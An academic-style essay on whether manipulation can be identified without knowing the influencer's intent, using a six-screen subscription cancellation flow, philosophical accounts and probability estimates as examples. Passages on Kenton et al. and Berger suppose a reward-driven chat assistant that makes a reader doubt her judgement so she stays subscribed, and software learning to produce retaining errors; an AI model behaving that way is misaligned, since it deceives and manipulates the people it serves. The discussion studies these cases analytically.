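The argument from Othello assumes that the two Othellos are affected in the same way, which some philosophers would deny. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) challenges a group of views about free will on which being subject to another agent's will in itself makes a significant difference to a person's freedom and responsibility. If one of these views is right, two people could have exactly the same thoughts and one could still be less free. So the disagreement is partly about whether being under someone's control affects the target even when it doesn't change what the target thinks or feels. The idea that it does is plausible in Iago's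 case, since he would have tried another lie if the first had failed. But software that sends one message after another until a reader gives in also adapts to resistance, and it is not obvious that the software needs a mind to control the reader.

### Falling short of an ideal

Anne Barnhill takes over Noggle's idea that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Under her 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an influence manipulates someone if:

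- it acts directly on her beliefs, desires or emotions;
- it makes her fall short of the ideals that apply to them; and
- falling short in that way usually goes against her own interests, or probably does so in the circumstances.

Noggle's definition covers attempts, whereas Barnhill's requires the influence to work. A cancellation page that wore nobody down would not have manipulated anyone.

*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an earlier workshop draft by Barnhill, explains the conditions through test cases. In one, a father secretly gives his daughter the drug ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip to Brazil. Barnhill does not think that drugging people is manipulation, so she requires the influence to be direct, although she admits that the word is imprecise. The condition about interests is meant to handle a case in which a political adviser tells a president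 that invading a country will get him re-elected. A president moved by this is far too self-interested, but the adviser seems to have persuaded rather than manipulated him. Barnhill cannot simply require that the target end up worse off, because a nurse can manipulate a stubborn patient into taking his heart medicine by flirting with him. She therefore considers whether the way the target falls short is usually bad for people.

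The draft also shows how similar aims can lead to different verdicts. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in its window, both hoping the smell will attract buyers. Barnhill thinks only the homeowner manipulates people, because a pleasant smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie but not to buy a house. This seems right, but the example does not prove that the homeowner's mind is irrelevant, since she presumably knows the smell is a bad reason to buy her house.

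In the draft, Barnhill still required intention and judged people by the manipulator's own ideals. The 2014 wording mentions neither, so it can serve as an external definition, but the omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind about intention.

To apply this definition to the news site, an observer needs to know how the six screens affected a reader's state of mind and whether that state falls short of an ideal. The reader can report some of the effects, but whether she would have been in a better state without the screens is a counterfactual question. Whether her state falls short of an ideal is a judgement about how people ought to think and feel, which no observation can settle. Under this definition, a reader who still believes she should cancel but gives up on the fifth screen because she is tired has probably been manipulated, even if the screens came from a merger of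 billing systems.

A reader who stops because her train has arrived is different, because putting off the task may be sensible. Barnhill calls this manipulation of a situation, in which someone changes the circumstances so that the best response is the one the manipulator wants. Her example is a partner who ends a disagreement about a camping trip by asking the children who wants to go. She says she has no account that covers both kinds. This is a serious gap for the news site, because a long cancellation route may retain many customers who have reasonably decided that they have better things to do.

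### Behaviour that an injustice explains

Klenk's indifference view is an account of acting manipulatively, and it concerns why an influencer chose a method. He gives a separate account of manipulated behaviour, which for him includes beliefs and emotions as well as actions. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and the injustice is what makes it manipulated. An injustice here is a violation, possibly quite minor, of a right or entitlement.

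Klenk supports this by varying the story of Othello. If Desdemona really has been unfaithful, Othello's belief is true, but he can still complain about how Iago led him to it, so the content of the belief cannot be what makes it manipulated. If Iago is honest and Othello gets his false belief from a bad dream, Othello's situation is tragic, but Klenk does not regard his behaviour as manipulated, because no injustice produced it.

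An injustice can cause behaviour without explaining it in the relevant way. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it except a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Klenk says her love of the piano is not manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. But Othello would also have formed his belief in similar circumstances without an injustice, if an honest but mistaken friend had passed on the same evidence. To separate the two cases, Klenk needs a rule about which circumstances to hold fixed, and he acknowledges that the idea of a relevant explanation needs more discussion than he gives it.

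An injustice can occur without any particular person committing it. Klenk cites Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which wrongs people in their capacity as knowers. In the 1970s many women could not adequately describe sexual harassment because there was no shared way of talking about it, and no individual was keeping them in that position. Klenk argues that technology can likewise contribute to injustices without having intentions. He even says that a city's architecture manipulates residents if low underpasses keep them from a public beach they are entitled to visit. This is hard to accept, because the residents may know exactly where they want to go and what is in their way, and most people would say that the city excludes them rather than manipulates them.

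Whether the news site manipulates a particular reader depends on a moral question, whether readers are entitled to leave as easily as they joined, and a counterfactual one, whether that reader would have left if the cancellation process had been shorter. If readers have this right, the six screens manipulate a reader who would otherwise have cancelled, regardless of who designed them or why, but not one who would have kept paying anyway because she had forgotten about the subscription. If readers have no such right, and the site violates no other right, the screens are only a nuisance.

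### What an informed person would endorse

Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI-generated text than the one people apply to each other. He defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions".

People are in semi-ideal conditions when someone has presented them with all the available information relevant to a choice and they have had enough time to think for a choice of that difficulty. Information is available if humanity as a whole has it, for example on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that people in these conditions understand everything they read or reason well.

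The definition depends on what the person would endorse, which may differ from what she would choose. For example, a reader who knows little about her subscription would be wise to look up the terms before deciding. If she had all the information, she would have no reason to look anything up, but she could still endorse doing so for someone in her actual position.

Tarsney prefers this to an objective standard because he does not want developers or regulators to decide what is good for people. Under an objective standard, an AI system might be allowed, or even required, to exaggerate the benefits of exercise for a listener's own good. His standard also concerns outcomes, not how the person reached a decision. Suppose the site's false line about a young reporter losing her job shames a reader into staying, and the reader would endorse staying on informed reflection. The line is deceptive under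 Tarsney's parallel definition for beliefs, but it is not manipulative with respect to the reader's choice. Renzo, who thinks people can be manipulated into doing what they have reason to do, would disagree.

The definition covers linguistic output of any length, so it applies to the list of losses and the half-price offer but not obviously to the number of screens. Even if we extend it to the whole design, the verdict depends on the reader. The screens are manipulative if they keep someone who would endorse leaving, but they may help someone who was cancelling in a temper. Deciding between these cases requires knowing what the reader would endorse under hypothetical conditions, though Tarsney chose conditions that researchers could approximate by giving people information and time. He adds that testing every AI system this way is "not remotely realistic to do at scale".

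### Language agents and what benefits them

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind consider AI systems whose only actions are to produce text. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, as a result of at least one of the following:

- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
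- the person has adopted a faulty mental state; or
- the person is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

Each item on the list corresponds to a rival theory of manipulation, and the definition includes them all. Kenton and colleagues leave out intent because they think a language agent can behave manipulatively without intending to.

They keep one internal condition, the benefit, to distinguish manipulation from error. They grant that this would be unusual in an account of human manipulators, because it is not always clear what counts as a benefit to a person. But engineers often know what they trained an AI system to achieve, and can check whether a person's response served that objective. In their discussion of deception, Kenton and colleagues also consider inferring the system's objective from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney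 thinks that relying on the training objective is too narrow, and that inferring the objective from behavior brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to a machine.

Suppose the news site replaces its six screens with a chat assistant that receives a reward for every subscriber it keeps. The assistant makes a reader doubt her own judgement, and she stays. Engineers can find the benefit in the reward records, but they still have to establish why she stayed. If she stayed because of the doubt, the assistant manipulated her. The original screens are probably manipulative too if we apply the definition to them and treat the firm as the influencer, since the firm benefits when readers stay and makes refusal tiresome.

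Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover jokes, plot twists and frightening pictures of what smoking does to the body. They accept this because they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps the person. Tarsney objects that people who simply follow a trustworthy system's advice may also count as having had their deliberation bypassed. This objection is strong if "manipulative" is a criticism, but much weaker if the word only marks behaviour for review.

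### Accidents and honest errors

Suppose an employee at the news site mistypes the deadline for cancelling, and hundreds of readers miss it. Most people would call this a mistake, but on Tarsney's definition the notice is manipulative, because it tends to lead readers away from what they would endorse. Barnhill's 2014 wording seems to give the same result, since the readers have a false belief that costs them money. That wording may even count the stranger whose face gave Daniel a desire to drink as a manipulator, unless "influencing" someone means more than having an effect on him. Klenk can say that the stranger has done Daniel no injustice. But if readers are entitled to accurate terms, the mistyped deadline wrongs them, and Klenk would have to say that their behaviour is manipulated.

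The benefit condition cannot rule out errors, because some errors benefit whoever makes them. The firm collects hundreds of extra payments because of the typing error. The same is true of software that tries messages at random. If a false message about the neighbours keeps a reader subscribed, the system receives its reward the first time, before it has learned anything. Benefit is more informative across many messages. Random errors should sometimes hurt the system and sometimes help it, while behaviour that the system has learned because of its reward should mostly help. This pattern suits the purpose of Kenton and colleagues, who want to pick out manipulation that a system's objective encourages, but an observer cannot use it to tell whether a single beneficial message was an accident.

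Tarsney can accept that accidents count because he wants to protect people from harmful effects, not to capture how people ordinarily use the word. He argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is happening inside it. But he concedes in a note that a system that intends to deceive might succeed in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not.

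That concession matters for predicting what a system will do next. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, criticises behavioural definitions of deception, including Tarsney's, for grouping simple, less dangerous cases with strategic ones and for giving researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Berger would require the system to have states that guide its behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. A strategic deceiver must have something like a desire that the target believe a claim and something like a belief that the claim is false. These requirements are less demanding than they sound, since Berger attributes very limited states of this kind even to thermostats.

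Berger is writing about deception, but the point also applies to the news site. If an employee mistyped the date, correcting it solves the problem. If software produced the wrong date because wrong dates retain subscribers, it may soon produce another error that retains them just as effectively.

### Whose standard?

Barnhill's account needs a source for its ideals. If they are the manipulator's own, as in her draft, an observer would again have to know the manipulator's mind, while an objective standard would face the disagreement that led Noggle to avoid one. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* criticizes many philosophical accounts for overlooking how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If most readers were already deciding about their subscriptions carelessly, their bad decisions after seeing the six screens are weak evidence about the screens. An observer would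 need to show that the screens made their reasoning worse.

Klenk acknowledges that his account needs a theory of justice, but he also says that whenever we are prepared to call behaviour manipulated, there will be some injustice to find, "however minor". This makes the account hard to test, because a defender can always answer a proposed counterexample by finding a small injustice in it. Klenk also explains the injustice of Iago's treatment of Othello by pointing to Iago's lack of concern for Othello's reasons, which is a fact about Iago. To get the same result for the cyborg, he needs an injustice that doesn't depend on the cyborg's attitudes, such as a violation of Othello's entitlement to the truth.

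Tarsney's standard is less open to dispute because it relies on the target's own view. Someone still has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough, but people who disagree about justice or the good life could often agree on those things. Its drawback is that some people may endorse arrangements that harm them even after reading everything available. Klenk discusses women in India, described by Martha Nussbaum, who had come to accept abuse or unequal pay as normal. Information might change some of their minds, but if it did not, statements that encouraged them to put up with such treatment would pass Tarsney's test. Under Klenk's account, their acceptance would still count as manipulated if injustice explained it.

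Accounts that look at the influencer also need a standard, but Noggle can use whatever standard the influencer holds. Anyone who ignores the influencer has to find a standard elsewhere and defend it.

### Being manipulated and being culpable

If manipulation doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, it may be unclear whom to blame for it. Klenk's distinction between being manipulated and acting manipulatively offers an answer, because either can occur without the other. The six screens might manipulate readers even if they came from merged billing systems and nobody at the firm had acted manipulatively. If a rival publisher designed screens to wear readers down but every reader canceled anyway, the publisher would have acted manipulatively, and might deserve blame, without having manipulated anyone.

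Culpability is a separate question, because it depends on what people knew, wanted and could have done. Klenk acknowledges that an account of manipulated behaviour may not satisfactorily answer some questions about culpability. But he argues that this doesn't excuse the people who invent or deploy a technology, just as doubts about whether soldiers are responsible don't excuse the officers above them. He also thinks we should focus on forward-looking responsibilities, such as the duty to prevent people from being manipulated.

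This is a good answer to the complaint that external accounts do not identify a culprit, because they do not need to identify one. It also limits what a finding of manipulation can justify. If the six screens manipulated readers, that may be enough reason to shorten the route and refund the payments, even if the screens were an accident. To punish the managers, a court would also need to know what they intended, or at least what they knew and failed to correct.

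## Weighing several signs when none is decisive

Each account so far includes at least one condition that every case of manipulation must meet, such as an aim, a disregard for reasons or an injustice. Some philosophers doubt that any such condition exists. They think that secrecy, pressure, selfish motives and clouded judgement all count towards calling an influence manipulative, but that an influence can lack any one of them and still be manipulation. If they are right, an observer who cannot establish intent can still assess the charge by asking how far the other features support it.

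### A concept without a checklist

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", a term she borrowed from William Alston. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Online manipulation* that Alston used it for words that depend on several conditions when nobody can say sharply which combinations are enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ackerman connects manipulation with features such as pressure, deceptiveness, shrewdness, unethical conduct and playing on non-rational impulses. She holds that no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

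Two people could agree about how hard the grey link is to see, how tired readers get and what the managers wanted, and still disagree about whether the news site's six screens are manipulative, because they weigh those facts differently. This differs from the vagueness of a word like "tall", where people who disagree draw the line at different points on one scale.

Shlomo Cohen's book *An Elusive Concept* (2025) develops the idea further. It argues against defining manipulation through its relation to persuasion, deception or coercion, and many of its examples lack something that other accounts require. In one, a friend keeps wavering between two options, although everyone can see which one he will choose and that it is the best for him. Someone who cares about him worries that the offer will lapse, so she hurries and irritates him until he shouts that he will take it. Cohen regards this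 as manipulation, although the friend makes no mistake and the person hurrying him wants nothing for herself. By contrast, a man who lies to a passer-by just to get rid of him is a poor example of manipulation, because the liar has no plan in which the passer-by plays a part and no interest in how the passer-by's mind works.

Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept. None of its criteria is necessary, and an influence that meets more of them is closer to the prototype. As Cohen (2025) lists them in *Manipulation*, there are ten, and they fit the four conditions only loosely:

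- Two concern intent: what kind of intention the influencer has, and how intense it is.
- One resembles gain: whether the influencer acts for their own sake. A firm can profit from an influence without having exerted it for that reason.
- One is non-transparency.
- One is close to autonomy violation: bypassing or subverting the target's rational control.
- The other five are getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, the effect on the target, making the target a pawn in a grand plan, and how little influence people would normally expect in the situation.

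The last of these is unusually easy for an outsider to check. Customers expect a salesman to praise a car, but not to find arguments against cancelling on a page headed "Cancel".

How people combine the criteria is less clear. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) suggests that they do it by a kind of perception: as the features of an influence gradually change, it reaches a threshold where people begin to see one person operating another like a machine. This plausibly describes how people judge, but it offers little help to two inspectors who see different things in the same six screens.

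Context also matters. Cohen discusses the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on how the two people understand each other, it could be a reminder of the consequences of refusing, an attempt at pressure or an outright threat. An outsider with only a transcript couldn't tell which, so even an exact record of the wording may not be enough to classify an influence.

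### Complaints that do not need the word

Anne Barnhill and Sophie Gibert respond to the trouble over definitions by asking a different question. Barnhill argued in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the "specific feature(s) of the influence that sparks the charge of manipulation" and asking whether such influence is objectionable. A reader's complaint about the news site would then become three smaller ones: the link is hard to see, the firm asks on its form for reasons it doesn't need, and the half-price offer wastes her time. She might be right about the link and wrong about the offer, and nobody would have to decide whether the six screens amount to manipulation.

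In a 2023 paper, Gibert proposes a "Reductive View", according to which manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target. She says in the abstract, reproduced by the website Soziopolis, that autonomy matters here only in the sense that people have rights against interference by others.

Gibert's argument relies on influences that seem to make someone's reasoning worse without wronging them. Parmer (2024) describes several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters seem cheap. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charming and a family man. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking bad shots. Gibert thinks that whether these influences count as manipulation doesn't settle whether they are wrong, so we can skip the first question and ask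 which right, if any, they infringe.

Parmer doubts that this avoids the problem. Philosophers disagree about rights at least as much as about manipulation, and one of the disputed rights may be a right not to be manipulated, which nobody can assess without some idea of what manipulation is. He discusses Gibert's example of Molly, who wants to date Tom and truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is not tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says Molly wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that she offers no general theory of rights against interference to support this right, and that such a theory would somehow have to forbid misleading people while allowing others to manipulate them.

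This is a good objection to Gibert's view as a theory of what makes manipulation wrong. It matters less to an official who already has a list of consumer rights and only wants to know whether a site has infringed one. But even with the practical approach, the official knows only what to ask about a site once someone has complained, not which of several thousand sites to examine or whether several mild faults together point to something worse. To decide that, the official needs a way to combine the faults.

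### Turning signs into a probability

Cohen treats the criteria as part of what makes an influence manipulative, not as evidence of manipulation. But if the criteria tend to occur together, someone who can check only two of the ten can still use those two as evidence about the rest. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, weighs that evidence by comparing how often a sign appears in manipulative cases and in innocent ones, and by taking into account how common manipulation is to begin with.

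All the figures in the following example are invented. An inspector looks at 1,000 cancellation flows, meaning the series of screens that customers go through to cancel, and 20% of them are manipulative. Non-transparency appears in 70% of the manipulative flows and 30% of the innocent ones. Impaired choice, for instance a high share of customers who set out to cancel and give up, appears in 60% of the manipulative flows and 10% of the innocent ones. If the inspector knows only that a particular flow is non-transparent, the probability that it is manipulative is

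(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37%.

The same calculation gives the other results.

| What the inspector has found | Manipulative flows that fit (of 200) | Innocent flows that fit (of 800) | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Non-transparency | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Impaired choice | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Both, if independent within each class | 84 | 24 | 78% |
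| Both, if they tend to occur together | 100 | 64 | 61% |

The fourth row assumes that the signs are independent within each class. Among manipulative flows, for example, non-transparent ones would be no more likely than the others to impair choice. The inspector can then multiply the rates, so both signs appear in 42% of manipulative flows (70% of 60%) and 3% of innocent ones.

The assumption is probably false, because one design choice can produce both signs. A pale grey link hides the way out and also causes people to give up, so multiplying the rates would count the link twice. In the last row, the two signs are therefore assumed to appear together in 50% of manipulative flows and 8% of innocent ones, while each sign's overall rate is unchanged. The probability of manipulation is then about 61%, hardly more than the 60% for impaired choice alone.

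The result also depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If only 5% of flows were manipulative, a flow showing both signs would have a probability of being manipulative of about 42% if the signs were independent and 25% if they occurred together as in the last row. An inspector who applied rates learned from a notorious industry to a respectable one would accuse too many firms.

Whether 61% is high enough depends on what the inspector wants to do. Of the 164 flows in the last row, 64 are innocent, which might be acceptable for a letter asking the firm to explain its design, but not for a fine. The inspector could add other signs, such as a gain to the firm, which some legal presumptions already use in a similar way. Each added sign would need its own rates and an estimate of how much it overlaps with the others.

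### Where the rates would come from

To find out that 70% of manipulative flows are non-transparent, someone has to collect manipulative flows and count the non-transparent ones. They need some other way to tell which flows are manipulative, because if they used non-transparency, the figure would be 100% by definition. If manipulation requires intent, they need evidence of intent, and the inspector was using external signs because that evidence was not available.

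This calibration problem affects the cluster account too. Cohen's account suggests relying on the judgement of people who know the whole story, but that includes what the influencer wanted. Someone who thinks intent is irrelevant can leave it out, but must then establish something else that is hard to observe, such as what readers would endorse with full information.

Intent has to be established only for the sample, not in every later case, so the problem is less severe than it may look. Doctors can calibrate a blood test on a few hundred patients who have had a biopsy, then use it on patients who have not. Investigators likewise need a sample of flows whose status they know, or a way to do without one.

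### Opened files and assigned aims

Lawsuits and investigations make some companies' files available, and these may show what the managers wanted. An investigator could collect such cases, classify each by its files, and count how often the external signs appear in each class. Files can be ambiguous, but the greater difficulty for such a count is that they come from an unusual group of companies.

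Suppose an agency investigates every flow that shows at least one of the two signs, and no others. With the invented rates, and assuming independence, it would find non-transparency in about 80% of the manipulative flows it investigated and about 81% of the innocent ones. It would conclude that non-transparency is useless as a sign, even though, across all flows, it is more than twice as common in manipulative ones as in innocent ones. This happens because few innocent flows impair choice, so most of the innocent flows the agency investigates were selected for being non-transparent.

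An agency could avoid this by demanding files from firms chosen at random, including firms nobody had complained about. That would be intrusive, and many of the firms would have done nothing to deserve it. But the agency could do it once for a few hundred firms and then use the rates for several years, or until designers changed their methods.

In an experiment, researchers can assign people's aims instead of having to discover them. They might ask one group of web designers to build a cancellation page that helps customers do what they have decided, and another group to build one that keeps customers even if they have decided to leave. Other people would then try to cancel, and the researchers would record how often each sign appeared.

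Each instruction would have to follow a particular account of manipulation. "Keep as many customers as you can" might produce the recklessness Baron describes or the indifference Klenk describes. "Make them too tired to go on" would come closer to Noggle's account, in which a manipulator wants the target to fall short of an ideal. Researchers could give each instruction to a different group of designers and compare the pages. If the pages looked alike, researchers could not tell from external signs which aim a designer had, although they might still be able to distinguish both groups from designers who wanted to help.

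Such an experiment would have weaknesses. Designers following instructions for an afternoon have no sales targets, lawyers or earlier test results, so their pages may be cruder than those of a real firm. Some might quietly disobey an instruction they disliked. Others might try to help but make a confusing page through lack of skill, which would at least show how often incompetence produces the same signs as manipulation. The experiment also cannot show what share of real flows is manipulative, because the researchers decide how many designers receive each instruction. They would need to get that figure elsewhere, and in the example, changing it from 20% to 5% reversed the likely verdict.

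### Estimating without a reference standard

In 1980 the statisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of two diagnostic tests when nobody knows the true status of any individual case. Their concern was medicine, but the method could in principle work for cancellation flows, with the two signs as the tests.

An investigator would look for both signs in two populations, say news sites and gyms. In each population, they would measure the proportion of flows with both signs, with only non-transparency and with only impaired choice. The proportion with neither sign follows from these. The six measurements give six equations, which can be enough to find the six unknowns: the rate of each sign in manipulative flows and in innocent ones, and the share of manipulative flows in each population.

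For this to work, three assumptions have to hold:

- Within each class, the signs are independent.
- Each sign is equally common among manipulative flows in both populations, and equally common among innocent flows in both.
- The populations contain different shares of manipulative flows.

The investigator must also assume that the signs are more common in manipulative flows than in innocent ones. Without this assumption, the equations have a second solution in which the two classes are swapped.

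Suppose that 20% of news sites and 50% of gyms have manipulative flows, and that the invented rates hold in both. If the signs are independent, the investigator will find both on 10.8% of news sites and 22.5% of gyms. With large enough samples, the investigator can recover the correct rates of 70%, 30%, 60% and 10% from these two measurements and the other four, without reading any memos.

But the signs probably tend to occur together, as in the last row of the table. The investigator would then find both signs on 16.4% of news sites and 29% of gyms. Solving the same equations would wrongly show impaired choice in 77% of manipulative flows and fewer than 1% of innocent ones. The investigator would conclude that a news site with both signs is 99% likely to be manipulative, when the true figure is 61%. The investigator could not detect the mistake from the data, because finding the six unknowns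 uses all six measurements and leaves none to check the result. A third population or a third sign can provide a check, but only if the new data meet similar assumptions.

The assumption of equal rates is also doubtful. Gyms might keep members by making them cancel in person at an inconvenient hour, under rules the gyms state openly. Non-transparency would then be less common among manipulative gyms than among manipulative news sites.

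Even if every assumption held, the method would only divide flows into two groups that differ in how often they show the signs. The groups might not be manipulative and non-manipulative flows, but old and new websites, or firms with large design teams and firms with small ones. To rule this out, someone would have to examine at least a few flows from each group in more detail, and if manipulation requires intent, look for evidence of it. Hui and Walter's method could reduce the number of flows that need this closer examination, but some probably still would.

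### Borderline cases

The cluster account itself gives rise to an objection to all of this. If manipulation has no sharp boundary, there may be no fact about whether a borderline flow is manipulative. Saying that it is 61% likely to be manipulative would then be like saying that a man of average height is 61% likely to be tall. Everyone may already know his exact height, and measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall.

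The usual reply is that a concept can have clear cases without a clear boundary. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a passage by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists study mountains without an exact definition of a mountain. Iago is clearly a manipulator, and a page with a working "Click here to cancel" button is clearly not manipulative. An investigator can estimate the rates from cases like these and leave the disputed ones out of the sample.

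This answers the objection as far as calibration goes, but the rates probably overstate how well non-transparency separates manipulative flows from innocent ones. On Cohen's account, cases are clearer when they meet more of the criteria, one of which is non-transparency. A sample of clearly manipulative flows will therefore contain a larger share of non-transparent ones than manipulative flows in general, and a sample of clearly innocent flows will contain a smaller share than innocent flows in general. An inspector who applied these rates to ordinary flows would be too confident in judging them.

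The reply also doesn't settle what the 61% means for a flow in the disputed middle. Often the inspector is uncertain because facts are missing, and reading the managers' emails would settle the matter. But sometimes people who had read all the emails would still disagree. Investigators could separate these two kinds of uncertainty by giving judges the full story of each flow in the sample and letting them answer "manipulative", "innocent" or "unclear". They might then report that, of flows with both signs, the judges called 50% manipulative, 30% innocent and 20% unclear. A firm whose flow was judged unclear could not clear its name by handing over more documents, and an agency that wanted to act against it would have to say which features of the design it objected to.

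## How well intent can be established

An investigator needs to know what the designer wanted in at least a few cases before she can estimate how often a pale grey link accompanies manipulation. A court needs to know this about a single case if the law makes intent part of the offence. Intent can be hard to establish because manipulators often have reasons to hide their aims, some are mistaken about their own aims, and in a large firm it may be unclear whose aim counts.

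### Hidden and deniable aims

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation by its nature involves deception about the manipulator's aims, because a manipulator always projects an intention that differs from her real one. Iago, for example, poses as Othello's friend. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, defines political manipulation partly by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. One of his cases is a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing to look like utility bills. If anyone complained, its staff could say they just like plain envelopes.

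If either of them is right, an influencer's own account of her aims is nearly worthless as evidence, because manipulators and honest people will both profess good intentions. But some manipulators seem to hide nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, where the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention, but this may not help, according to the encyclopedia, since nagging still seems to work, and still seems to be manipulation, when the nagger could not deny it.

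Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, makes the same objection with the example of a mother who reminds her daughter of the hardship of raising her in order to influence a trivial decision. The daughter recognises what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. Bělohrad had tried to pre-empt such cases by asking whether the manipulator could be explicit about what she was doing, whatever the target might guess. Cohen replies that the guilt-inducing behaviour is what influences the daughter, and that such behaviour can succeed even when the target understands it.

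Bělohrad can also reclassify influence that isn't hidden as coercion. This is hard to believe of Cohen's pharmaceutical sales representatives, whom companies often choose for their looks. The doctors they visit know what the representatives want and prescribe more of the promoted drug anyway, but nobody forces them to.

Cohen has the stronger argument, and it means that intent is sometimes easier to establish, because some manipulators say what they want. The teenager has made it plain that he wants a phone, but he has not said whether he wants his parent to be persuaded or to give in from exhaustion. On accounts like Noggle's and Renzo's, what matters is how he wants to influence his parent, and people who are open about their goal may not disclose that.

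### Proving somebody a liar

Bělohrad accepts that nobody should call a person a manipulator without good evidence of ulterior motives. He thinks such evidence is difficult to get, but "no more difficult than proving somebody a liar". Proving that is itself hard, at least for observers who have only the person's words and manner to go on.

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, judges with no special equipment or background information tried to tell which people were lying and which were telling the truth. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

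Judges classified 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so a judge's verdict is very weak evidence. If one speaker in five is lying, a judge's belief that a particular speaker is lying raises the probability from 20% to only about 23%.

Later researchers objected that the experiments left out most of what people use to catch liars. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had discovered, and most had found out afterwards, through other people, physical evidence or a confession. When J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave participants background facts about the situation, their accuracy rose to about 75%. The low figure in the meta-analysis therefore applies to judging people by how they talk and behave, and investigators with documents and witnesses should do better.

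The results apply only partly to manipulation. Someone who hides an ulterior motive misrepresents himself much as a liar does, and observers are probably no better at seeing this in his face than at spotting a lie. But a manipulator need not say anything false. The chemist's rival, who mentions a real discovery to set off a monologue at dinner, has said nothing that the facts would contradict, so background information may reveal manipulation less often than it reveals lies.

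### What people know about their own motives

Even a manipulator who wanted to be honest might misreport their intent. The best-known evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

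In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would.

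The researchers acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The shopper may be unable to identify the cause by introspection but still know how she decided.

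That distinction matters for manipulation. A manager may not realise that she wanted to keep more subscribers because she envied a rival publisher, but an investigator mostly needs to know that she wanted to keep them and how she meant to do it. The stocking study is weak evidence that she would be wrong about either. It is a bigger problem for accounts that include aims the manipulator is unaware of, such as the aim behind Joan's gifts.

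Experiments on "choice blindness" go a little further, because participants defend a choice they did not make. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes the usual design. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces, then explain the choice while looking at the picture, but on some trials the researchers have secretly switched it for the other one. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants in the first such study reported only 13% of the switches. On most of the others they gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected, and the wording of these explanations did not differ significantly from that of genuine ones.

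The size of the effect depends on who the participants are and when researchers ask them. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar detection rate, 16.9%, for a computerised version in Singapore. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of switches at the time, but the rate rose to 55–58% when researchers counted detections reported afterwards. Some adolescents may have noticed and kept quiet, in which case the immediate figure exaggerates how much people miss. Others may have claimed to have noticed only once they knew about the trick.

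A fluent and sincere explanation does not prove to an investigator that the stated reason played any part in the decision. A designer who sees six cancellation screens in the current version of the site may sincerely explain them as protection against accidental cancellation, even if nobody thought of accidents when the team built them. But a choice between two strangers' faces takes seconds and has no consequences, whereas a firm may spend months on a cancellation page. People probably remember such a decision better, though they also have more reason to remember it in a way that favours them.

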